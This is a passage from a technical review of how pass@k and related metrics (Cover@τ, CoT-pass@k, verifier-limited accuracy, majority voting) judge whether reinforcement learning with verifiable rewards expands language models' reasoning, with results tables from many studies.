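Because the integral stops at p, a question contributes at threshold τ only if its success probability is at least τ. In the average over all questions, the contribution at τ is therefore multiplied by the share of questions that reach τ, which is Cover@τ:

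pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ.

The weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1) integrate to 1. At k = 1 they are equal for all thresholds, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As k grows, the weight concentrates on thresholds near zero. The table gives the share of the weight that falls on low thresholds.

| k | τ below 0.001 | τ below 0.01 | τ below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
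| 32 | 3% | 28% | 97% |
| 128 | 12% | 72% | above 99.9% |
| 1,024 | 64% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

At k = 1,024, nearly two thirds of the weight is on success rates lower than that of the random guesser on AIME.

If one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every τ, its pass@k is at least as high at every k. So when two pass@k curves cross, the Cover@τ curves must cross too, and they show at which success rates each model leads. On one set of probability questions from the OMEGA benchmark, Dragoi and colleagues found that the base model had a much higher pass@k than its RLVR-trained versions at large k. It also led in Cover@τ for τ below 0.01, but its coverage had already dropped sharply at τ = 0.025.

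They also compared five RLVR algorithms on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Reasoning Gym, they trained the models on two algebra tasks and tested them on integration. For OMEGA, they averaged scores across five mathematics tasks with test questions unlike those in training. KL-Cov and Unlikeliness are variants designed to keep a model's answers diverse. The figures are percentages.

| method | Reasoning Gym pass@1 | Reasoning Gym Cover@0.2 | Reasoning Gym Cover@0.8 | OMEGA pass@1 | OMEGA Cover@0.2 | OMEGA Cover@0.8 |
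|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | 49.7 | 55.7 | 39.7 | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 59.7 | 66.0 | 48.7 | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| GSPO | 56.1 | 57.7 | 48.0 | 18.0 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| PPO | 57.9 | 60.0 | 55.7 | 18.4 | 22.7 | 13.7 |
| KL-Cov | 58.6 | 62.0 | 56.3 | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 |
| Unlikeliness | 44.0 | 51.7 | 34.0 | 17.0 | 20.9 | 11.9 |

On Reasoning Gym, GRPO ranks first on pass@1 and Cover@0.2 but third on Cover@0.8, behind KL-Cov and PPO. On OMEGA, KL-Cov leads on all three metrics, while GRPO moves from fourth on pass@1 to joint second on Cover@0.2 and back to fourth on Cover@0.8. Some of these rank changes mean little, since GRPO, GSPO and PPO are within 0.5 points of each other on OMEGA's pass@1. The base model differs more clearly from the trained models. It solves 14.9% of the OMEGA questions at least one time in five but only 1.1% at least four times in five, while even the weaker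 trained models solve about 12% at least four times in five.

A threshold screens out guessing only if it is higher than a guesser's success rate. Random choice among four options is right 25% of the time, so it would score 100% on Cover@0.2. Cover@τ is also computed only from final answers, as Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge. The rate of correct answers doesn't show whether the reasoning is sound, because a faulty method can give the right answer every time and a flawless solution can appear only once in a thousand samples.

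### CoT-pass@k: checking the reasoning as well

Wen and colleagues proposed CoT-pass@k, which counts a sample as a success only if its final answer is correct and a checker approves its chain of thought, the reasoning written before the answer. The estimate uses the usual pass@k formula, but c is the number of samples that meet both conditions.

The checker is itself a language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, because there are too many long solutions to check by hand. It judges each solution three times, and Wen and colleagues plot separate results for solutions that pass at least one check, at least two, or all three. They also checked the model's verdicts by hand on some of the hardest problems.

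Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR, for k up to 1,024. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one and sometimes overtook it. On CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. It was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model soon produced sound solutions too. There was no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's physics problems and free-form answers, since the RLVR training had used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

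RLVR rewards only the final answer, but Wen and colleagues use a simple model to explain why it can also improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability α, and flawed reasoning with a lower probability β. If a share s of the samples is sound, the average reward is sα + (1 − s)β, which lies between β and α. Sound samples therefore score above the group's average and flawed ones below it, so GRPO makes the sound ones more probable. This holds only on average, because a flawed solution with a lucky answer earns the same reward as a sound one. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the share of correct answers with approved reasoning rose from the first steps. But after 180 steps, many solutions to the easier training questions were still flawed, even though nearly all the answers were right.

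*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) reports a similar improvement in a much smaller model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, with GPT-4o as the checker. When the trained model's final answer was correct, its reasoning was more coherent than the base model's.

### Whether the checker notices bad reasoning

These results depend on the checker, and AI judges make mistakes. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested Wen and colleagues' checker and two larger models by planting errors in 720 correct solutions. The table shows how often each checker approved the altered solutions.

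| change to the solution | Wen and colleagues' checker | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90% | 98% | 93% |
| one number changed in the middle | 92% | 98% | 93% |
| only the final answer changed | 71% | 34% | 18% |
| the same wrong answer used throughout | 62% | 54% | 25% |

None of the checkers reacted to a wrong number in the middle of the reasoning, and deleting the last quarter of the reasoning lowered approval by only 3 to 8 points. The two larger models rejected many wrong final answers but accepted more of them when the reasoning contained the same wrong number, so their verdicts depended heavily on whether the reasoning and the answer agreed.

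Replacing pass@k with CoT-pass@k also lowers scores less for newer models. With Qwen3.6 as the checker, pass@64 exceeded CoT-pass@64 by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 23.0), but by only 4.1 points for Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 models (2.7 to 5.5). The checker approved 62% of correct answers from the Qwen2.5 models and 95% of those from the newer models.

The gap that Wen and colleagues found on AIME may still be real despite the audit. They studied a Qwen2.5 model, for which the measure still makes a large difference. Mistaking a rhombus for a square is also a much bigger error than one altered number, so a checker could catch the first and miss the second. But because of the audit, a higher CoT-pass@k is weak evidence of sound reasoning until people have checked a random sample of the approved and rejected solutions from both models.

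The checker's errors matter more when k is large. Suppose a model reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning in 1% of its samples, and the checker wrongly approves one in ten of these. Each sample then has a 0.1% chance of being a false success, and at k = 1,024 the question counts as solved 64% of the time, as it does for the random guesser. Requiring three approvals would reduce the 64% to about 1% if the three checks erred independently. Checks by the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so the real reduction would be smaller.

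### Where luck explains little

Chance matches are much less of a concern when the answer is a program or a formal proof. Random code will practically never pass unit tests, and a computer-verified proof is valid however the model came to write it. Yue and colleagues also found crossovers on programming benchmarks, which lucky numerical guesses cannot explain.

Mathematics benchmarks can also make guessing hard. The answers in FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, are large numbers or complex mathematical objects, and its designers aimed for less than a 1% chance of a correct guess. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on the benchmark. The share of problems solved at least once rose from 29% with one run to 46% with all 32. The second run added 5.4 percentage points, while the last 16 together added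 only 1.5.

Epoch AI then picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and ran GPT-5 on each another 100 times. All 1,000 attempts failed. If each attempt had even a 1% chance of a lucky guess, the probability of that result would be about 1 in 23,000. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the rise from 29% to 46%, and repeated sampling probably revealed problems that GPT-5 could sometimes solve.

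Defenders of large k can also reply that a rare solution is valuable whenever someone can recognise it. Brown and colleagues make this point about code and formal proofs, where automatic checking turns higher coverage directly into better performance. The argument is much weaker for AIME, where answers are checked against a known answer key. A new problem has no answer key, so a correct number among 1,024 candidates is of little use unless there is another way to identify it.

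Even for code, the argument depends on how reliably the tests reject wrong programs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* argues that when tests sometimes accept wrong programs, they limit accuracy no matter how many samples are drawn. For example, if 0.1% of a model's programs are correct and another 1% are wrong but pass the tests, only one in eleven passing programs is correct. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that some program passes, but doesn't make a passing program more likely to be correct.

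### Stopping at a smaller k

Some researchers avoid the problem by not using a large k. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) stop at k = 32 in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*. They argue that a very large k gives flawed reasoning more chances to hit the right answer, adds noise and makes models harder to tell apart. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) uses k = 8 for a practical reason, to limit computation.

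On AIME, stopping at 32 samples per question removes most of the risk of lucky success, since random guessing would solve only about one of 30 questions. But a safe limit depends on the type of answer, because with four options, 32 random guesses include the right one more than 99.9% of the time. *ProxyThinker* (2025) therefore removes all multiple-choice questions from its test set before computing pass@k.

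Limiting k to 32 also excludes much of the range in which base models have overtaken trained ones. In Zhou's results on Omni-MATH, for example, the curves crossed only after k = 64. A method that leads at k = 32, as Le and colleagues report for theirs, could therefore still fall behind the base model at larger k.

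## The view that training can raise the whole curve

Other researchers think the crossovers that Yue and colleagues found reflect how people have trained these models so far, not a limit of reinforcement learning. They argue that a trained model can stay ahead of its base at every k with longer training, better-chosen questions or some outside help.

Papers that defend this view make different claims. Some show only that the trained model scored higher at every k tested. Others show that it solved questions on which the base model failed in all n attempts, and some conclude that it gained an ability the base model lacked. A lead at every k establishes neither of the stronger claims. Suppose training raises the success rate on every question from 1% to 2%. The trained model then leads at every k, by 25 points at k = 64 (73% to 47%), but it only succeeds more often on questions the base model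 could already solve.

### Giving reinforcement something to reward

RLVR can use a question only once the model has produced a success on it. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculate how often a group is useful. If the model solves a question with probability p and draws G answers, the group contains both successes and failures with probability

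1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

For groups of 16, this is about 81% when p is 0.1, 15% when p is 0.01 and 1.6% when p is 0.001.

The case for longer training follows from these numbers. A question with p = 0.001 gives a useful group about once in 63 visits, so a short run may never see one. A longer run probably will, and each rewarded success makes the next one more likely. This fails if training on other questions pushes p towards zero first, which is how Zhou explains the loss of coverage.

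If successes are too rare for a model to learn from, even in a long training run, researchers can add easier questions. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes a search task on branching graphs in which a model trained on both easy and hard cases began to solve the hard ones. According to the paper, easy cases teach steps that hard cases also need, such as following a branch to its end and then backtracking.

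Training can also start with partial credit. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), an all-or-nothing reward, given only to programs that passed every test, failed from the start. Training therefore began with a reward for each test passed and switched to the all-or-nothing reward later. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test, so stopping after 400 steps would have suggested that the method didn't work. The rate then climbed, and by the end pass@k was nearly 100 percentage points above that of the starting model.

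### Longer training on more kinds of questions

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) made the case for longer training, starting from the model R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) summarize the result in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. By their account, prolonged training found strategies that base models could not reach even with extensive sampling, particularly on tasks where the base model started out weak. Yang (2026) later re-tested the ProRL model on competition mathematics in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* and found that it scored below its base model at large k. But the base model already solved 60% of those problems in one attempt, so they are not the kind of task for which *ProRL* makes its strongest claims.

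Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of variety in the training data. Their dataset, GURU, contains 92,000 questions with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, science, logic, tables and "simulation", where the model predicts a program's input or output without running it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for three passes through the data and Qwen2.5-32B for two, drawing 16 answers to each question.

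On AIME24, the curves for the 7-billion-parameter trained model and its base model crossed at k = 64, while the 32-billion-parameter trained model stayed ahead of its base at every k plotted. On Zebra puzzles, which require combining clues to fill in a grid, both trained models stayed ahead of their bases. The smaller one levelled off at around k = 32, and the larger one was still improving at the end of its curve.

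Cheng and colleagues suggest that the results on the puzzles differed because the base models' pretraining data contained few of them. In smaller experiments with 3,000 training questions per domain, scores in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the training questions came from another domain. Scores in logic, simulation and tables improved mainly when the questions came from the same domain. Models that other groups trained from the same base models on mathematics or science scored about 1 out of 100 or less on the puzzles, compared with 39 and 45 for the GURU models.

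This is good evidence that practice on the puzzles mattered. It is weaker evidence of a general new skill, because Cheng and colleagues generated puzzles of the same type for both training and testing. The AIME24 result is weaker still, because the benchmark has only 30 questions, the curves have no confidence intervals, and there is one trained model of each size. Yue and colleagues also found crossovers with a 32-billion-parameter model, so size alone does not prevent them.

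The result also depends on how far training has gone. Over about the first 160 steps, the smaller GURU model's pass@1 rose while its score at the largest k fell sharply. After that, both rose slowly. In Yue and colleagues' run, by contrast, pass@256 on Omni-MATH kept falling between steps 150 and 450. They trained on only 2,000 questions, so repeated questions may explain the difference, but neither study varied the number of questions alone.

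Cheng and colleagues also found that raising top-p or the temperature improved the trained model's score at large k. They normally used a top-p of 0.7, which limits each token choice to the most probable tokens that together hold 70% of the probability. A solution that needs a token outside that set can never appear, however many samples a researcher draws.

### A curriculum with worked solutions

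Cai and colleagues report some of the largest gains at large k. They started with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and trained them on a subset of a mathematics dataset, DAPO-Math-17K, which contained about 1,950 questions for the Qwen models. Training ran for three rounds, each with the same steps:

1. Sample every question 256 times and sort the questions by how many attempts the first success took.
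2. Choose 20 to 43 questions that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts or not at all, and fine-tune it on a teacher model's worked solutions to them.
3. Train with GRPO on a range of questions that includes the hardest but leaves enough that the model can sometimes solve.

The table gives the percentage of questions solved within 256 attempts, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500.

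| starting model | base | ordinary RLVR | curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The ordinary RLVR results ranged from a gain of 14 points for Qwen3-8B to a loss of 15 for Llama.

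It is hard to attribute the gain to reinforcement learning because the models also received worked solutions. Each model received only 60 to 103 of them over the three rounds, but they contained reasoning from outside the model, and Cai and colleagues did not test a model that received the solutions without reinforcement learning. Distillation raised the whole curve in Yue and colleagues' experiments, and in Yang's controlled runs supervised fine-tuning alone kept a model ahead of its base up to k = 4,096. The curriculum results therefore fit both the idea that a model needs outside information to improve at large k and the idea that reinforcement learning can build on a small amount of it.

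Cai and colleagues also report no confidence intervals, and a 13-point gain on AIME is only four questions. Their main table lists a curriculum pass@1 of 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, but the appendix lists 46.1% for pass@1 and 63.9% for pass@2.

Some of the base scores are surprisingly low. Qwen3-8B and the DeepSeek model are newer than Qwen2.5 and can reason at length, yet they solved only 23% and 17% of AIME 2024 in 256 attempts, compared with 47% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A token limit that cut off long answers could have caused this. If so, part of the improvement may come from learning to finish within the limit.

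Other groups have changed the training objective instead. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MaxRL and reports that a Qwen3-4B model trained with it for 1,000 steps solved every AIME 2025 problem that its base or a GRPO-trained version solved, plus three more. *CurveRL* (2026), which reweights the training questions, reports beating the base model in 9 of 10 comparisons, with k up to 1,024 for a 1.7B-parameter model and 512 for a 4B-parameter one. But in the same comparisons MaxRL lost ground to the base model, so its advantage seems to depend on the set-up.

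Whether reinforcement learning raises the whole curve may also depend on the model it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning mainly made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce.

### Easier access to facts the model already holds

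A trained model can score higher than the original model across a wide range of k without having learned anything new about the test questions. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Reasoning*, using factual questions that models had to answer directly, without written reasoning. They trained the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B with GRPO for eight passes through up to 10,000 questions, and removed test questions that asked for facts also in the training set.

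Accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose from 30% to 46% for Llama, with similar gains for the other two models. The trained models did better than the base models at every k up to 64, and with one or two attempts they often did as well as the base models did with 16 or 32. By k = 256 the gap was much smaller, because the base models had found many of the same answers.

Yang and colleagues conclude that training made stored facts easier to retrieve. The models could not have learned the tested facts from the training questions, which did not contain them. The gains also depended on how often the base model had already produced the right answer. Among questions that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, the trained models correctly answered about 52% of those for which the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the base model's 128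 samples. They still correctly answered 6% to 13% of those for which it had never appeared in those samples.

Those last questions would count as "newly solved" in a comparison based on 128 samples. Some of the answers may be better guesses, but the most natural explanation for the rest is that the base model had stored the fact but rarely produced it. The training questions showed the same pattern. Those with no successes in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone recovered about 83% of the full gain. The model made five attempts at each question in each of the eight passes, and when a rare correct answer appeared, the reward made that answer more likely.

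### What zero successes can show

A run of failures puts an upper limit on a model's success rate p but cannot show that the rate is zero. Setting the probability of n failures in a row, (1 − p)^n, to 0.05 gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| attempts, all failed | upper limit on success rate | 3/n |
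|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17.1% | 18.8% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 256 | 1.16% | 1.17% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 0.29% |

A question whose success rate is at the limit has a 95% chance of at least one success in another n attempts. So it is not surprising when further sampling finds solutions, as it did for the AceReason questions.

The same uncertainty affects lists of questions that only one model solved. If two identical models each solve a question 0.3% of the time and make 256 attempts each, there is about a 25% chance that only the first will solve it, and the same chance that only the second will. A benchmark with many such questions will show both gains and losses even if training has changed nothing, so the gains are hard to interpret without the losses. Cai and colleagues count 538 questions that the base models failed in 256 attempts, of which the curriculum models solved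 226. Their totals imply that the curriculum models also missed 38 questions that the base models had solved. That balance favours the curriculum, but the counts are not fully reliable, because they include 86 unsolved questions for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while its pass@256 scores imply 53.

A smaller difference is much less convincing. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool, using 200 training questions and 1,000 steps of GRPO. They tested it on 100 questions that required two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. The trained model solved five questions that the base model had failed 64 times and missed one that the base model had solved. If each of those six questions were equally likely to favour either model, a split at least this uneven would occur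 22% of the time. On 100 mathematics questions unrelated to the training, the trained model solved three that the base model had missed and missed three that the base model had solved.

Selecting problems because a model solved them adds a further bias. In their experiment with combined models, Zhang and colleagues found eight problems that the combination solved at least once in 16 attempts and that the base and trained models each failed in all 16. The combination's accuracy on the eight was 9.4% in those attempts but 3.6% when they drew 256. Its initial success was partly luck, so they did not count these problems as evidence that the combination could solve problems the trained model could not.

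### Looking for a new ability

Zhai and colleagues define capability expansion as solving a question that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. No finite experiment can establish this, and given Brown and colleagues' point about unlimited sampling, the definition may rule out expansion altogether. Zhai and colleagues explain their own results in terms closer to the sharpening view, saying that training shifted the model towards those of its existing strategies that more often led to a correct answer.

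A more useful test sets a practical number of attempts and examines how the trained model solves the questions. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built an artificial task in which a program can check every step. They pretrained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time. They then used GRPO to train it to reduce a long string to a single target letter, rewarding only correctly formatted solutions that ended in the right letter.

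The test had five difficulty levels with 16 problems each. The pretrained model solved nothing on the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model could solve such problems within 16. It had learned valid shortcuts that were absent from its pretraining data. For example, if the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", two steps turn "bae" into "a". The trained model did this in one step and reused such shortcuts on other problems. Shortcuts became more common than ordinary steps only after about 12,500 training iterations, which again supports training for longer.

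This is stronger evidence than a pass@k curve, because the researchers knew what the model had seen and could check its reasoning. But they set the difficulty by limiting answers to 256 tokens, which left too little room for the ordinary step-by-step solution to the harder problems. With a higher limit, the pretrained model might have solved some of them without shortcuts. Training clearly added a more compact procedure.

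Abdulsalam and colleagues found something similar in Qwen3-4B, which they trained to simplify Boolean circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model reached compressed solutions that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024, though the starting model could sometimes produce them.

### Evidence from larger models

Most of the evidence for this view comes from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The GURU curves extend it to 32 billion. Yang and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, whose accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 35% to 50%. However, they plotted pass@k only for the models with 7 or 8 billion.

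*KARL* (2026) covers a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air (about 106 billion parameters). After three rounds of reinforcement learning on search tasks, the model's best score among k attempts was higher than the base model's at every k up to 16. The trained model scored higher with two attempts than the base model did with 16.

The paper cites this as evidence of new capabilities and adds that, in a related training run, 37% of the questions that the base model had failed 16 times became partly solvable. But 16 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 17%. A model that solves a question 3% of the time has a 61% chance of failing it 16 times in a row, and a 39% chance of solving it at least once in the next 16 attempts without any training. Hardly any questions moved in the other direction, so the improvement is probably real. Sixteen attempts are too few to show whether the larger model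 would keep its lead at k = 256 or 1,024, where smaller trained models have often lost theirs.

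## The view that only the selected answer counts

Someone who asks a model for a program or a number needs a single answer, so something has to choose among the samples. Pass@k leaves out that choice. Critics conclude that extra samples count as a gain only if a usable selector can find the good ones. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, argue that coverage describes what a model could achieve with a perfect checker, which most applications lack.

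Coverage can be much higher than the accuracy of the selected answer. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the stored samples from Brown and colleagues' study and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 98% coverage on 128 MATH problems, while majority voting stayed near 43%.

### How false passes limit accuracy

Suppose a checker accepts or rejects each sample, and the system returns the first one it accepts. A sample is correct with probability a. Correct samples always pass, and wrong ones pass with probability f. Each draw then has three possible outcomes: a correct answer passes (probability a), a wrong answer passes (probability (1 − a)f), or the checker rejects the sample and the system draws again. Rejections don't affect later draws, so the answer that finally passes is correct with probability

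a / (a + (1 − a)f).

For a = 0.2 and f = 0.1, this is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.08) = 0.71, so 29% of the answers that pass are wrong, whatever the budget.

If the system stops after k samples and counts as failing when none passes, its accuracy is the ceiling times the chance that at least one sample passes. Iyengar gives this as (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^k), where s = a + (1 − a)f is the chance that a single sample passes. The formula also holds if the system picks at random among all the samples that passed.

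| k | pass@k | accuracy of the selected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 100 | above 0.99 | 0.71 |

The ceiling is lowest on the hardest questions. With f = 0.1, it is 0.99 for a question the model solves 90% of the time and 0.09 for one it solves 1% of the time. A passing answer is more likely to be right than wrong only if a is greater than (1 − a)f. To meet this condition on a question the model solves once in a thousand samples, the checker would have to accept fewer than about one in a thousand wrong answers. Such questions account for most of the rise in pass@k at large k, and they are also where false passes most limit the accuracy of the selected answer.

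A checker that passes some wrong answers can remove a crossover. In an earlier example, a base model solved two questions with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and training changed these to 0.9 and 0. The base model overtook the trained one at k = 4. With a checker that passes 10% of wrong answers, it overtakes at k = 5. With one that passes 30%, the base model's accuracy never exceeds 0.43, while the trained model starts at 0.45 and stays ahead at every k.

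Rejecting correct answers lowers the ceiling further when the checker also accepts some wrong ones. If the checker in the first example accepted only half of the correct answers, the ceiling would fall from 0.71 to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.08) = 0.56.

### Weak models and incomplete tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this ceiling for code. They used the tests that come with the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP as the checker. They then determined which passing programs were correct using HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same problems. Their models ranged from Vicuna-7B and CodeGen to Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, so the scores themselves are now of historical interest. They used at least 50 programs per MBPP problem and, for most models, 200 per HumanEval problem.

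One HumanEval problem asks for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B wrote a function that also converted them to whole numbers, turning 2.5 into 2. The function passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the more extensive tests.

Such errors made up a larger share of the passing programs for weaker models. For several of these models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy with a single sample, so by the formula above they could not match that accuracy however many programs they wrote. Most of the effect came from problems whose tests were poor. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of the 321 MBPP problems in the analysis, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct.

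These errors would not have shown up if the original tests had been used both to choose the programs and to grade them. Every program that passes then counts as correct, so selected accuracy equals pass@k. This is true of the 77.5% that Chen and colleagues reported for Codex when they used the unit tests to pick a program.

The term "false positive rate" can cause confusion. Stroebl and colleagues use it for the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve. Iyengar uses it for f, the share of wrong programs that pass, and found that f rises with model ability, ranging from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o across 17 models on HumanEval. Iyengar presents this finding as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' result, but it concerns a different quantity.

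Both findings can be true because the share of passing programs that are wrong also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a weak model solves a problem 10% of the time with f = 0.015, and a strong one solves it 90% of the time with f = 0.31. About 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's wrong programs are more likely to pass, probably because they are closer to correct ones, but it writes far fewer of them.

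Anyone who compares a base model with its trained version should therefore measure f separately for each. Scores with a cut-off can have the same problem. On MATH-500, 16 of 19 reward models passed wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar reset the cut-offs so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so.

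### When another attempt costs more than it gains

The calculations so far treat a wrong answer as no worse than no answer, so further attempts never lower accuracy. That assumption fails if wrong answers do harm, as a hidden bug in released software might. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a value of 1 to a correct program and 0 to returning no program, and subtracted a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 for a wrong program that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. If the penalty is high enough, it is best to make no attempts. At low penalties, however, the Code Llama and Command models gained from many more attempts, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

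Every sample comes from the same model, but later attempts are worse because the system solves easy questions early, so the questions that reach a third attempt are mostly hard.

A simple model in the paper's appendix shows how this works, with numbers based on Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of the questions are easy, and the language model solves them 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. Correct programs always pass the tests, and so do 25% of wrong ones. The table shows what happens on each attempt if all earlier ones failed the tests and the penalty for a wrong program is 1.

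| attempt | share of remaining questions that are hard | share of passing programs that are wrong | average value of the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% | +0.45 |
| 2 | 83% | 42% | +0.07 |
| 3 | 97% | 58% | −0.06 |

The best limit here is two attempts. With a penalty of 2, it is one.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same effect in mathematics. Human experts rechecked answers that had passed an automatic checker and found more errors among those that had taken more attempts to obtain. The paper estimates the share of passing answers that are wrong as (1 − a)f divided by the rate at which answers pass, where a is the share of samples that are correct and f is the share of wrong answers that pass. If 1% of wrong answers pass and only one sample in 50 has passed on a hard question, that answer has roughly a 50% chance of being wrong.

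### Why majority voting levels off

Majority voting needs no checker, but its accuracy also has a ceiling. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer, so the vote settles on the model's most common answer. Bay and Yearick prove that benchmark accuracy converges to the share of questions on which that answer is correct, if there are no exact ties.

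With 256 stored samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for each MATH-500 question, coverage reached 88%, while voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. On GSM8K, with up to 10,000 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage reached 100% and voting levelled off at 87%. On about one GSM8K question in eight, the model produced the right answer at least once but produced a wrong one more often.

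The correct answer can win with less than half of the votes. On MATH-500, only 20% of the questions had a success rate above one half, yet voting got 45% right. If 30% of the samples give the correct answer and the errors are spread over many different values, the correct answer still gets the most votes.

Accuracy from voting levels off early because, on most questions, one answer is clearly more common than the others. When the correct answer leads the most common wrong one by a probability gap Δ, the chance that the wrong one ties or leads after k samples is at most exp(−kΔ²/2). The 1/Δ² rule of Huang and colleagues comes from this bound. For a gap of 0.3, the chance is below 6% after 64 samples. For a gap of 0.05, the bound takes about 2,400 samples to fall below 5%. After the first few dozen samples, more votes therefore change the result mainly on questions where two answers are almost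 equally common.

### Combining votes with scores

In *Best-of-Majority*, Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) studied how voting and best-of-k selection by a reward model's score perform as the number of samples grows, measuring the loss in quality compared with the best possible answer. Their theory covers systems that submit several answers, but the results below are for a single submission.

For majority voting, they prove that on some questions the loss never shrinks, however many samples the system draws. For ordinary voting, a question whose most common answer is wrong is enough to show this. They prove it even for votes weighted by perfectly accurate scores, but that proof relies on partly right answers that outvote the best one. If every answer were either right or wrong, giving wrong answers zero weight would solve the problem.

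Selection by score fails differently, because drawing more samples can increase the loss. If the correct answer has probability q, the system needs on the order of 1/q samples to find it. But Di and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss grows with the number of samples k, at least in proportion to √(kε²), until it reaches a constant level. Here ε² is the score's average squared error over the model's samples.

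The average squared error can be small even when the scorer is badly wrong about rare answers. Suppose a wrong answer appears once in 10,000 samples, and the scorer rates it 1 instead of 0, higher than the correct answer. That mistake adds only 0.0001 to the average. But the selector chooses this answer whenever it is in the pool, which happens about 1% of the time with 100 samples and 63% of the time with 10,000.

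Best-of-Majority groups samples that give the same answer, discards every answer whose share of the samples is below a threshold, and picks the highest-scoring answer that remains. Discarding rare answers helps because a small average scoring error limits the error on any answer the model gives often. If the correct answer has probability 0.1, the threshold in the proof is 0.075, and with enough samples every remaining answer has a true probability of at least 0.025. When the average squared scoring error, ε², is 0.0001, the error on such an answer is at most √(0.0001/0.025), or about 0.06. Any remaining wrong answer then scores at most about 0.06 and the correct one at least about 0.97, so the selector chooses correctly.

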